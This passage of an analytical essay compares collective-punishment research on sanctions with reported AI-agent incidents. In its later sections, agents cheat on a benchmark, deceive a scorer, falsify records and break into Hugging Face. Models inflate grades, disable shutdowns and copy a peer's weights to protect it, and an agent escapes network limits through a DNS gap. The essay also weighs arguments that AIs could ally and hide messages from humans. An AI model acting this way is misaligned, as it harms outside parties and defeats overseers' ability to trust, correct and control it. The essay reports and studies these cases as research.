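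Frye suggested that the sanctions did not rally support for the government because they were narrow and did most people little harm, which made them hard to use as propaganda. That is plausible, but he had no comprehensive sanctions to compare them with. Propaganda also seems to have had limited effect. State media blamed the sanctions for slow growth, but when interviewers reminded people of Russia's poor economic performance since 2014, support for the government fell sharply among both its supporters and its critics.

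### Votes in the regions that lost trade

Gold and colleagues looked at votes instead of opinions. If sanctions produce a rally, Putin should have gained most where they did most damage. Measuring the damage was difficult because the price of oil and the value of the rouble also changed in 2014. The researchers therefore used a standard model of international trade to calculate what each region would have exported in 2014 and 2015 if trading with each foreign country had remained as easy as before. A region's exposure to the sanctions was

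(exports without sanctions − actual exports) ÷ exports without sanctions.

A fall in the oil price lowers both export figures, so it shouldn't count as damage from sanctions. The average district lost 1.7 percent of its exports by this measure.

They then compared the last elections before the sanctions with the first ones afterward in about 2,200 districts. For each extra percentage point of exports that a region lost, the vote share of Putin and his party rose by about half a point. Most of this gain came from the Communists, who campaign largely on the lost greatness of the Soviet Union. The liberal opposition neither gained nor lost. Exposure to the sanctions did not predict how votes had changed between the two previous elections, so the hardest-hit regions do not seem to have already been moving towards Putin before the sanctions.

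The effect is real but easy to exaggerate. The Kiel Institute's *Sanctions against Russia*, a press release about the study, reported that the sanctions increased the vote share of Putin and his party by an average of 13 percent. A 13 percent increase on the 60 percent they had before would be 7.8 points, more than their entire gain of 6.3 points. The study's estimates imply that the average district's loss of exports added about 0.8 points (1.7 × 0.486), or 13 percent of the gain.

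Comparing regions can't detect an effect that was the same everywhere. If the news had made all Russians rally behind the government, support would have risen equally in hard-hit and unaffected regions, and the comparison would have missed it, just as it would have missed a nationwide loss of support. The comparison does remove most of the effect of Crimea's annexation, which people celebrated all over the country. Some of that effect would remain if regions closer to Europe, which lost more trade, also cared more about the conflict.

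Electoral fraud is unlikely to have created the pattern. The official results contain suspiciously many round percentages, such as exactly 75 percent for Putin, but these did not become more common where exposure was greater.

Gold and colleagues could not separate targeted sanctions from wider ones. In *Did Sanctions Help Putin?* (2019), Aleksandra Peeva studied only targeted sanctions, comparing polling stations near a sanctioned firm with others. Between the presidential elections of 2012 and 2018, Putin gained more support at the stations near those firms. Voters there may have been angry on their employer's behalf, or the government may have looked after the firms and their workers. Either way, targeted sanctions can increase local support for the government even if most of the country hardly notices them.

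Alexseev and Hale found that sanctions slightly reduced support for Putin, while the studies of votes found that sanctions slightly increased it. A gain of 0.8 points would have been far too small for Frye's surveys to detect. So it's unclear whether the sanctions of 2014 helped or hurt Putin, but any effect these studies measured was small compared with the 15-point rise in his approval that spring.

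### Gas prices in Ukraine and labels in Israel

Russia was itself the punisher in a dispute with Ukraine in 2005 and 2006, when it cut gas exports and the price rose sharply. The cut had political aims, though Russia never called it a sanction. Seitz and Zazzaro (2020), in *Sanctions and public opinion*, compared people whose homes had centralised gas or heating, and who felt the price rise most, with people whose homes did not. Between 2004 and 2007, the first group was significantly more likely to shift towards supporting Western-style political and economic systems, which Ukraine's government favoured.

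Seitz and Zazzaro call this a rally, but they didn't measure support for the government. The survey included a question about how people would vote, but 50 percent of the answers were missing in 2004 and 40 percent in 2007. Someone angry about his gas bill could turn against Russia and towards the West without thinking any better of his own leaders. As in the Russian studies of votes, the comparison measures only the extra reaction of people who paid more.

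In both countries, the people whom sanctions hurt more moved towards the government's position. In Israel, a penalty that cost people very little had a similar effect. In 2015 the EU decided to label goods made in the West Bank so that European shoppers could avoid them. *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* (Grossman, Manekin and Margalit, 2018) found that the decision increased Israelis' support for hardline policies and their hostility towards Europe.

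They then ran a survey experiment that varied the type of sanction and who imposed it. Respondents were likely to support concessions only if a country they saw as a key strategic ally imposed a comprehensive boycott, a combination the researchers call extreme and unlikely. The experiment can separate the effect of a sanction's severity from the effect of who imposes it, which is rarely possible with real events. But respondents were imagining the boycott and might react differently if their own jobs depended on the outcome.

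### Comprehensive and targeted sanctions on Iran

The most direct comparison of comprehensive and targeted sanctions comes from Iran. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored broad sanctions on Iran's economy. In 2019 his government designated the Revolutionary Guards, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, as a terrorist organisation and imposed sanctions on the foreign minister, Javad Zarif.

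Rezaeedaryakenari, Ghafouri and Kasap (*Who rallies round the flag?*, 2025) used machine learning to classify nearly 2 million tweets from more than 1,000 Iranian influencers by their attitude towards the government. The table gives the estimated change in attitude after each measure. For scale, conservatives started out roughly 0.7 points more favourable than influencers who wanted to overthrow the regime.

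| Measure | All influencers | Conservatives | Reformists | Those who wanted to overthrow the regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the nuclear deal | +0.06 | +0.14 | +0.14 | 0.00 |
| Terrorist designation of the Guards | 0.00 | +0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sanctions on Zarif | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.13 | −0.07 |

Comprehensive sanctions improved attitudes towards the government about twice as much as the sanctions on Zarif did, and the designation of the Guards had no overall effect. The effects differed greatly between political groups. Reformists, the moderate political wing Zarif belonged to, rallied almost as much in response to the sanctions on him as to sanctions on the whole economy. People who wanted to overthrow the regime didn't rally in response to either, and became more hostile after the sanctions on Zarif.

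Tweets record what people said at the time, which makes them better than a survey that asks about sanctions years later. However, influencers aren't typical Iranians, software can misread irony, and other news in the same weeks could have affected what people wrote. The comparison also included only one comprehensive measure. Before Trump abandoned the deal, international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to it. Iranians may therefore have rallied because the United States had broken its word, not because the new sanctions were broad.

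Influencers may also have suffered less from sanctions than most Iranians. In *The Paradox of Economic Sanctions Against Non-Democratic Regimes*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Rezaeedaryakenari cites household records from 1991 to 2021 showing that sanctions made poorer Iranians switch from meat to bread, while richer households felt little effect. Poorer people did protest over economic hardship, especially after 2018. The protests failed partly because of brutal repression and, he thinks, partly because opposition politicians and activists inside the country rallied to the government instead of supporting the protesters. If he is right, the people with the strongest reason to restrain the government lost the allies they needed to do so.

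Farzanegan and Gholipour (2026), in *Economic Sanctions and Nationalist Solidarity*, looked for a rally-around-the-flag effect in the wider population. They compared Iranians' answers to the World Values Survey in 2005 and 2020.

| Iranian respondents | 2005 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Very proud of their nationality | 62.8% | 83.5% |
| A strong defence is the country's most important aim | 12.6% | 35.4% |
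| A great deal of confidence in the armed forces | 21.4% | 70.2% |
| A great deal of confidence in the government | 16.9% | 18.9% |
| A great deal of confidence in parliament | 12.5% | 19.9% |

They argue that sanctions were the only major shock from abroad in those years and the most credible reason for the change, though they accept that two surveys fifteen years apart can't establish a cause. Even that argument is too strong, because an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, a famous general in the Guards, in January 2020, about two months before the second survey. Huge crowds attended his funeral, and his death could easily have raised confidence in the armed forces. The average share of people who put defence first also rose across the survey's countries, from 11 to 21.8 percent, so nearly half of Iran's increase on that question may have been unrelated to sanctions.

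If there was a rally, it was for the nation and its army, since confidence in the government rose by only 2 points. The preliminary research note *Sanctions: Strike as a War, Perceived as an Economic Crisis* argues that the sanctions after 2018 caused no rally, because they exposed deep divisions and anger at the government's handling of the economy. Both accounts could be true of the same people, since someone can be proud of their country while furious with its rulers.

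### Russia since 2022, Iran since 2025 and the problem of honest answers

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Western countries responded with much wider sanctions. Putin's approval rose again. Gold and colleagues report a rise from 64 to 72 percent between February and April, while the Atlantic Council's *The reluctant consensus* (2024) reports a double-digit increase. The war and the sanctions began within days of each other, so their effects are again hard to separate. But the Atlantic Council points out that approval also rose during earlier wars that Russia started. One of these, against Georgia in 2008, brought no comparable sanctions, so war alone can probably produce such a rise.

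Ordinary Russians may not have felt the wider sanctions much. *Western Sanctions Have Largely Spared Ordinary Russians* (El Baz, Smeltz and colleagues) reports a wartime poll in which most people said that sanctions had not affected their daily lives. We can therefore infer little from continued support for the war about how Russians would respond to real hardship. An article published by LSE (2015) argued that sanctions were helping Putin at the time, but that lasting low growth would damage his claim to provide jobs and services. Frye's results from reminding people about the economy are consistent with this argument.

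Polls from a country at war may also be measuring fear. Since March 2022, Russians have risked prison for discrediting the army. Suppose that 65 percent of people approve of a leader both before and after a war starts, but the share of the others who claim to approve rises from 10 to 40 percent. Reported approval then rises from 68.5 to 79 percent, which looks like a rally even though nobody has changed their mind.

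A list experiment is one way to measure support for a war without any individual revealing his opinion. Half of the respondents might see three harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus "I support the war". If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, about 60 percent support the war. Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub ran a list experiment with Russian respondents after polls had put support for the war as high as 80 percent. In *Polls Say Russians Support Putin's War. Experiment Says Many Hide Real Views*, Chapkovski reports that a significant share of Russians were probably hiding their true views.

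Dishonest answers distort the results of an experiment like Frye's less than they distort a simple approval rating. If people exaggerate their support equally in every group, the difference between groups is still correct. The difference is wrong only if the reminder makes people more careful about what they say, which a mention of Crimea might well do.

The problem in Iran is at least as bad. GAMAAN, a group that polls Iranians anonymously online, says in an article for the Middle East Institute that telephone and doorstep surveys reflect fear of the state. It says its results match theirs on harmless questions but differ substantially on political ones. Its online samples may be biased the other way, since people who dislike the regime may be keener to answer. Fear can't easily explain all of Farzanegan and Gholipour's results, because most respondents declined to express great confidence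 in the government. But they may have thought it more dangerous to criticise the army.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, and the United Nations restored its sanctions that September. Research on Iranian opinion doesn't yet cover these events. Farzanegan and Gholipour's data end in 2020, and Rezaeedaryakenari and colleagues studied sanctions from Trump's first term. As in Russia, researchers conducting new surveys would also struggle to separate anger about sanctions from anger about bombs.

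### Breadth or perceived intent

Punished populations often turn against the punisher, as they did in Russia and Israel. Support for their own government rises less reliably, and mostly when the punisher attacks something they already value, as with Crimea for Russians and Zarif for Iranian reformists. Critics who expect collective punishment to unite people against the punisher are therefore often right that it causes anger, but that anger doesn't always benefit the punished government.

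If the breadth of sanctions caused people to rally behind their government, comprehensive sanctions should produce rallies and targeted ones should not. The average results from Iran fit this prediction, as does Frye's explanation for why Russians did not rally. The other results fit it poorly. In Israel, labels on a few goods hardened opinion, while the hypothetical comprehensive boycott increased support for concessions. In Iran, sanctions on one foreign minister shifted opinion among reformists almost as much as sanctions on the whole economy.

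People's view of the punisher's intentions explains more of how they respond to sanctions. Israelis would accept heavy pressure from an ally but resented light pressure from Europe. In a dissertation on sanctions, Liou found that information about sanctions made citizens less sympathetic to protests against their own government. A key reason was that they saw the sanctioning country as a threat.

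The stated purpose of a sanction also affects whether people rally behind their government. *In defense of international sanctions*, by Blauberger, Makaradze and Spilker, describes a study by Sejersen of US sanctions on Venezuela. People were less likely to rally when the United States justified the sanctions by appealing to human rights than when it called Venezuela a threat. Blauberger and colleagues ran their own experiment in March 2023 with 2,000 people each in Hungary and Poland, whose governments faced the loss of EU money for weakening the courts. Respondents judged packages of sanctions with randomly varied features. They were more accepting of sanctions that followed a fair procedure, that the EU presented as protecting the rule of law, or that the domestic opposition endorsed. A good explanation may achieve much less in Russia or Iran, which had less free media and weaker ties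 to the punisher.

Perceived intent is the better explanation, but researchers seldom measure it before sanctions begin, so it is easy to explain any rally afterwards by assuming that people thought the punisher hostile. The breadth of sanctions can also affect how people see the punisher's intentions, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model. To separate the effects of breadth and perceived intent, researchers would need to observe broad and narrow sanctions from both a trusted and a distrusted punisher. Grossman and colleagues did something similar, but with hypothetical sanctions.

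## How AI agents have treated one another's misconduct

Researchers who study sanctions rarely know what people thought of the punisher before acting, but AI agents leave better records. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that can use software tools and work on a task by itself for hours or days. Agents often write out their reasoning as they work, and developers can save it along with everything the agents do. The reasoning may not reveal everything that drives a model's choices, but researchers have no comparable record for Chechen villagers or Russian voters. Saying that an agent "wanted" something describes what it wrote and did, and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

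### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records for six days. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts and the messages the agents had sent each other.

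OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken into that way, and many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July some of them discovered that, although OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, they could leave messages for each other in software they all used. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually took part in the resulting message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

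The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret strings without breaking into anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents worked together on ways to deceive the scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts.

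The agents expected a selective penalty, in which each would fail only for its own cheating. They responded by working together to conceal it. At least 96 transcripts contain records that agents had falsified, although the cases the investigators found were all small tests. The agents also had no assurance that following the rules would protect them. An agent with an impossible task would fail if it followed the rules, so it had nothing to gain from honesty.

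Nobody had threatened to punish the agents as a group, so the incident shows how some agents treated one another's misconduct, but not how a collective penalty would have changed that.

### Why the agents joined

The 700 agents that took part were 58 percent of all those on the board, but that total includes agents that weren't active while the attack was growing. Of the 533 that were active then, more than 90 percent quickly joined. To find out why, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason it found for joining.

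| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or other agents' records in private data | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or the agents had divided it up | 25 |
| To reset the software the agent was supposed to break into | 25 |
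| To help peers, strengthen the collective or return a favour | 21 |

The model also classified about 60 of the agents as joining mainly to learn about the scorer and about 30 as joining mainly to find solutions or records, which leaves roughly 10 with any other main motive, including helping peers. Most agents seem to have joined because they thought the attack might help with their own task.

The investigators didn't have time to check these tags in detail. Their analysis relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, and other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. In the analysis, the model made a number of errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators noticed no lies from it but couldn't rule them out.

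Agents showed solidarity more clearly in how they helped each other on the board. They shared discoveries that were of no use for their own tasks, and the investigators noticed none of the free riding common in human groups. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but could give the others useful information. One agent promised to do this and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to "honor commit", arguing that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would help hundreds. The first agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in, though the investigators couldn't confirm this.

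In Heckathorn's models, members put similar pressure on one another when a group has settled on a norm of opposition. But the sacrifices may have been smaller than they seem, because recruiters looked for agents with little time left and many volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Even one agent with plenty of time left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

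It's hard to generalise from these agents because about 95 percent of them were copies of a single research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. When hundreds of copies face nearly the same situation, their choices are closer to one decision repeated many times than to hundreds of villagers deciding separately. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Their readiness to help strangers and take orders from them may have come from that training, which the investigators didn't examine.

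### Restraint among the agents

Many agents wrote that no one had authorised the attack, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined to take part at all after seeing that another agent was probably behind some malicious uploads to Hugging Face. A second agent found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to because of the ethical risk, but it went on using stolen credentials. Neither agent tried to restrain anyone else.

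In the clearest case of one agent restraining another, an agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to a researcher to ask for a private dataset. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access to something), and the first agent didn't send it.

The agent that cast this veto used the name 38148c. An agent with that name had also found the Hugging Face credentials that made the attack possible, and then the first way to get data out of the company's servers. A name on the board usually referred to the same agent throughout, so the agent that stopped the email was probably one of the leading attackers. This resembles Heckathorn's hypocritical compliance. The veto was easy to enforce because the other agent had asked for permission and no one had to give up anything valuable.

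Agents more often used vetoes to protect their joint work. They posted notices telling others to hold off while someone was using a shared resource, and complained when others ignored them. When one agent found that another had overwritten its work, it called the other agent reckless or malicious. So the board's members did police one another, but they mostly enforced the project's rules rather than OpenAI's.

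Policing of either kind requires members to know who did what. Members always know this in Fearon and Laitin's model, but on the board any agent could post under another's name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign messages with cryptographic keys, which let others check that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name. At least 19 agents posted keys that day and sent 429 signed messages. However, one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

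### No agent told a human

The investigators also searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the cheating or the attack. They found between three and six, or fewer than one in 200, and none of them alerted a human.

The agents gave more mundane reasons for keeping quiet than the fear of colleagues that silences some police officers. One noticed exposed credentials but decided that reporting them wasn't its task. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user", meaning that there was nobody in the conversation to tell. None of them looked for another way to report. Some treated the message board as the authority to turn to, and one that found a private key asked the board for urgent containment.

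The agents' silence is therefore weak evidence of solidarity. They had no obvious equivalent of Templer's sealed boxes. We can't tell from this incident how many would have used a reporting channel if OpenAI had given them one and told them to use it. But so few considered telling a human that the lack of a channel probably doesn't fully explain their silence.

### After OpenAI erased an earlier board

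Agents at OpenAI had built at least one message board before this one. After their activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated, and on 6 July it replaced the software where they had been leaving messages with a fresh copy, which erased the old board. OpenAI restarted its experiments on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July new agents had built two more boards, the second of which became the main one.

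The agents that built the new boards belonged to new runs, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that they knew about the old board or what had happened to it, so it would be a mistake to call their actions defiance. Villagers fear another curfew because they remember the last one. An agent in a new run has no such memory unless somebody gives it the information or trains the model on it. OpenAI's removal of the messages therefore couldn't deter agents that had never heard of it.

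Agents that were still running when outsiders intervened didn't necessarily recognise the intervention either. Early on 12 July many agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Activity on the board fell sharply, and Wijk and colleagues think some outside process had probably killed the agents. The next day Hugging Face locked out those that remained. Some noticed that they had lost access, but one guessed that the service was down for maintenance or overloaded and decided to wait, so it was unlikely to learn anything from the penalty.

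### Protecting a peer from shutdown

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents were mostly trying to improve their own scores. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) describes earlier experiments that tested whether a model with no such motive would act, without being told to, to keep another model from being shut down. The paper calls this behavior peer-preservation.

The researchers' scenarios involved a fictional AI company. In one, the model being tested had to grade another model's answers, which were so bad that an honest grade would lead to that model's shutdown. In another, it had to clear files from a server that held the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody asked it to protect the other model. It learned only how well the two had worked together, from company records or a memory summary, and the researchers expressed this as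 a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

All eight models tested protected their peers in at least some cases. They inflated grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied a peer's weights to another server, or behaved honestly only when they thought humans were watching. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer with a good record in 99.7 percent of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 percent. These are the most extreme results, from single models in particular conditions, and don't describe models in general.

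Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly. It refused tasks that would lead to a shutdown, called them unethical and argued that its peer deserved an appeal. It was also siding with its peer, but a person who receives a refusal can give the job to someone else, while a person who receives a falsified grade doesn't know there is any need to.

Test instructions can produce such behaviour artificially. Google DeepMind researchers found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves once the prompts stopped stressing how important their goal was. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. She also said the team didn't know why the models behaved as they did. They might have been playing a role, imitating patterns in their training data, or applying too broad an idea of harm learned in safety training.

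Other researchers later repeated the experiments with five of the models, running each condition 50 times. They confirmed that peer-preservation occurs and that models protect peers with a good record more than peers with a bad one. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also failed to reproduce its published Gemini 3 Flash results with an unchanged set-up, so Google may have altered the model in the meantime.

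The replication also tested whether the models were loyal to other AI systems in particular. The researchers kept the record of past collaboration the same but replaced the AI peer with a human employee, who would be fired if the model gave a low score. Across four models, they found no significant difference in how much the models protected the AI and the human. This suggests that the models were not siding with AI against people. A general reluctance to harm a colleague would explain the results equally well.

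The two rates may still have differed, despite the finding of "no significant difference". If this comparison also used 50 runs per condition, and a model protected its colleague about half the time, a single comparison could easily miss a gap of 15 percentage points. But it should have revealed a strong preference for AI peers, in which a model nearly always protected them and seldom protected people.

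Models also differed in how much they protected their peers. In the replication, reasoning for longer before acting made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peers more, while it made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, protect them less. In one family of models, the smaller versions generally protected their peers more than the larger ones.

These experiments bear on collective punishment only indirectly, because the shutdown targeted only one model and posed no danger to the model being tested. Among people, a selective penalty can reassure those it spares. The tested models still tried to protect the target, and since they were safe, fear for themselves can't explain their behavior.

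The peer had also mostly done poor work, which isn't the same as misconduct. A good record meant that it had cooperated well with the model under test. An agent could cooperate well with the model and still have attacked a company, so we can't conclude that models would abandon a peer that had done something seriously wrong.

### Experiments with shared losses and shared rewards

No published experiment appears to have threatened a whole group of language-model agents with a penalty for what one member did. The closest studies involve games in which a group can lose together, games in which agents can fine one another, and training in which agents share a reward.

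*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) includes a game of the first kind. Ten agents each receive 10 tokens a round for 10 rounds and decide how many to put into a common fund. If the fund ends with fewer than 100 tokens, there is a 50 percent chance that all the agents lose all the tokens they kept. An agent's fair share is 10 of its 100 tokens. If the other nine have put in 90, an agent that adds the last 10 keeps 90, while one that adds nothing keeps 50 on average.

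Agents don't reliably solve such problems. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites a study of 35 models whose decisions in a game of this type were far from the best for the group. It also cites research in which experimenters repeatedly kept the most successful instructions for agents and discarded the rest. Cooperation collapsed when they judged success by individual agent but persisted when they judged it by group. In all these games the loss follows from a shortfall in the total, with no offender for the agents to hand over and no punisher for them to resent.

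AI agents don't seem to be good at policing one another with fines. Peer punishment raised contributions in Chapkovski's experiment but not in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), partly because the agents often punished the wrong targets. A model with 32 billion parameters tended to punish those who contributed little, but the paper draws no firm conclusion about whether larger models punish better. Agents also showed almost no sign of retaliating. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave out in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12.

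When AI agents write their own rules, they tend to leave punishment to somebody else. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents deliberated about how to govern themselves in 30 runs. They proposed many penalties, all to be imposed by an overseer or the system itself. They never proposed that members give up their own resources to punish each other, although one of the games let an agent spend 1 token to take 3 from another. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) finds that models that reason at length before answering tend to free ride in games of this kind.

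If agents behaved the same way under a collective penalty, few would accept a loss to restrain an offender. But game tokens have only the value that a language model's instructions give them, so these results may be a poor guide to how agents act when the consequences affect their tasks.

Training has real consequences for a model because it changes how the model will behave afterwards. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine agents, all copies of one model, on a single shared reward. If eight agents did careful work and the ninth ruined the result, the training would discourage what all nine had done. The shared reward is therefore also a shared penalty, though for failing at the task rather than breaking a rule.

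As training went on, the share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent. Joint liability had a similar effect on borrowers in the Philippines.

Zarov and colleagues then tested how the agents responded to serious misconduct in three scenarios: a chance to take control from humans, a chance to join a cyberattack, and a request to sign a falsified safety report. At every stage of training, no agent took control or joined the cyberattack, and at least 99 percent of those asked to sign the report declined. But during training the agents became less likely to tell humans about the misconduct. Reporting fell and stayed low in the first two scenarios, while in the third it fell midway through training and then recovered.

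An agent that refuses to join an attack but tells no one about it is neither policing the offenders nor siding with them. Zarov and colleagues call this pattern insularity and suspect it arose because training never rewarded agents for reporting to anyone outside the team. Their experiments can't confirm this, or show that the shared reward was responsible. They plan to reward outside reporting in later training, which would test their explanation.

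## What a blanket response to AI would be likely to trigger

In Zarov and colleagues' tests, nobody threatened to penalize the agents for keeping quiet about one another. A blanket response is a measure taken against many or all AI systems for what one or a few did, so it affects them whether or not they keep quiet. OpenAI took such a measure in September 2026.

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs was looking for information about the author of a blog post. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system computers use to look up web addresses, and reached a public chatbot through that gap. It tested the route by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes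 at length from the report in which OpenAI explained its response. The company stopped that run, and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

Press accounts differ on what triggered the pause. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links it to the escape on 20 September, and OpenAI's own explanation supports this. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for the Associated Press that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed summer incidents in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites, so readers could easily conclude that those incidents caused it. The pause was OpenAI's second in three months. After the July attack on Hugging Face, the company had stopped running its frontier models in research clusters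 on work that could execute code.

### Precaution and punishment

OpenAI's pause in September was a precaution, not a punishment. The company blamed a gap in its own controls, which other models might also have found. It didn't claim that its other models had done anything wrong or should have stopped the agent.

The AI systems affected may lose just as much whether people act out of caution or anger. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model a conflict between humans and future AI systems that can pursue long-term goals about as well as people can. They count as an "attack" anything humans do to keep such a system from pursuing its goals, including shutting it down or retraining it, whatever the motive.

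But a precaution gives other systems even less reason to police one another than a punishment would. Villagers have a reason to talk if they expect that doing so will end a curfew. By contrast, OpenAI planned to resume work once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences further, and no model could make that happen sooner by reporting another. To deter misconduct, a company would have to announce a rule in advance, for example that it will retire every agent in a group if one of them attacks an outsider and none of the others reports it.

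### The case that AI systems would unite

Salib and Goldstein's model shows why a system might resist its owner. AI companies own their systems and can replace any that pursue unwanted goals. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent, the owner gains by replacing it. A capable system would expect this and might try to prevent it, perhaps by copying itself somewhere else. Humans would expect that too. Each side can attack the other or ignore it, with these illustrative payoffs:

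| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they left each other alone. Salib and Goldstein conclude that threatening the AI with penalties would add nothing, because it already expects humans to shut it down if they can. In the earlier numerical example, that expectation would put q, the probability of punishment without an offence, close to 1.

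The model treats all AI systems as a single player, so it assumes the unity that a blanket response is supposed to produce. Salib and Goldstein reply that the first system of this kind may be the only one that matters, since copies that had identical goals and could coordinate would act as a single decision-maker. Their reply doesn't apply to systems with different goals and owners.

A blanket policy could give even those systems a common interest. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 systems run for a year and each independently has a 5 percent chance of committing a serious offence.

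| Chance that humans shut the system down | Humans shut down only offenders | Humans shut down all 20 after any offence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 5% | 64% |
| System that never offends | 0% | 62% |
| System that never offends and stops one other from offending | 0% | 60% |

Under the blanket policy, perfect conduct lowers a system's risk by only two points, and restraining one of the others lowers it by about two more. If the systems together could prevent humans from shutting any of them down, each would escape the risk entirely. A system could gain from joining in without sharing the others' goals or caring what happened to them.

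Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, expects such systems to cooperate even without this incentive. In *AGI Ruin* he argues that people couldn't protect themselves by creating many equally powerful AIs with different goals. One of his concerns, according to *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), is that the AIs would cooperate well enough to function as one.

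*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* describes how systems far more intelligent than people might ally. They might come to reason so similarly that each could predict what the others would agree to without asking. They might read each other's code to check promises that people would have to take on trust. They could then build a successor that served all their goals in agreed proportions. They could hide their messages from human observers in ordinary-looking text. Humans couldn't take part in any of this, so the systems could leave them out of the bargain without any ill will.

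The essay also makes a simpler argument, which doesn't depend on such abilities. Colonial powers that hated each other still cooperated against the people they colonised, partly because they talked to each other far more than to those people. If a tribe offered to help one power against the other, the two powers could discuss the offer between meetings, and the rival could make a better one. AI systems that exchange messages much faster than people can read them would have a similar advantage. The blogger xuenay (2016) also doubted that humanity would gain by playing AIs with conflicting goals off against each other.

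However, colonial powers also fought one another, often with local allies, so the analogy shows only that rivals can unite. The argument also has little to do with punishment, because the AIs in the essay would be tempted to divide up what humans control even if humans had never punished anyone. If Yudkowsky is right about such systems, sparing the innocent ones wouldn't prevent an alliance. A blanket response would matter more for systems that might otherwise cooperate with people.

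### The case that they would not

An AI alliance would face the free-rider problem that Gould found in Corsican families. The first system to resist its owner would risk discovery, while the others would share any freedom it won, so each would prefer to let another go first. The allies would also have reason to fear one another, because two systems that want the same computing power for different purposes might fight over it once humans no longer restrain them.

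It is also unclear whether AI systems with different owners could inspect each other's code. A company has good reason to study how its own model works and to keep that information from a rival's model. Its staff might therefore understand the model better than any potential AI ally could.

Some writers hope that competition between AIs will protect people. According to *Cooperation with and between AGIs*, the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* predicts that a variety of AIs will provide checks and balances like those in the US constitution. The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument about law in his 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values*. He argued that people could prosper even among robots with different values if the robots used the same laws to keep the peace among themselves as they used with people. A blanket response would weaken that arrangement by withdrawing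 the law's protection from robots that had obeyed it.

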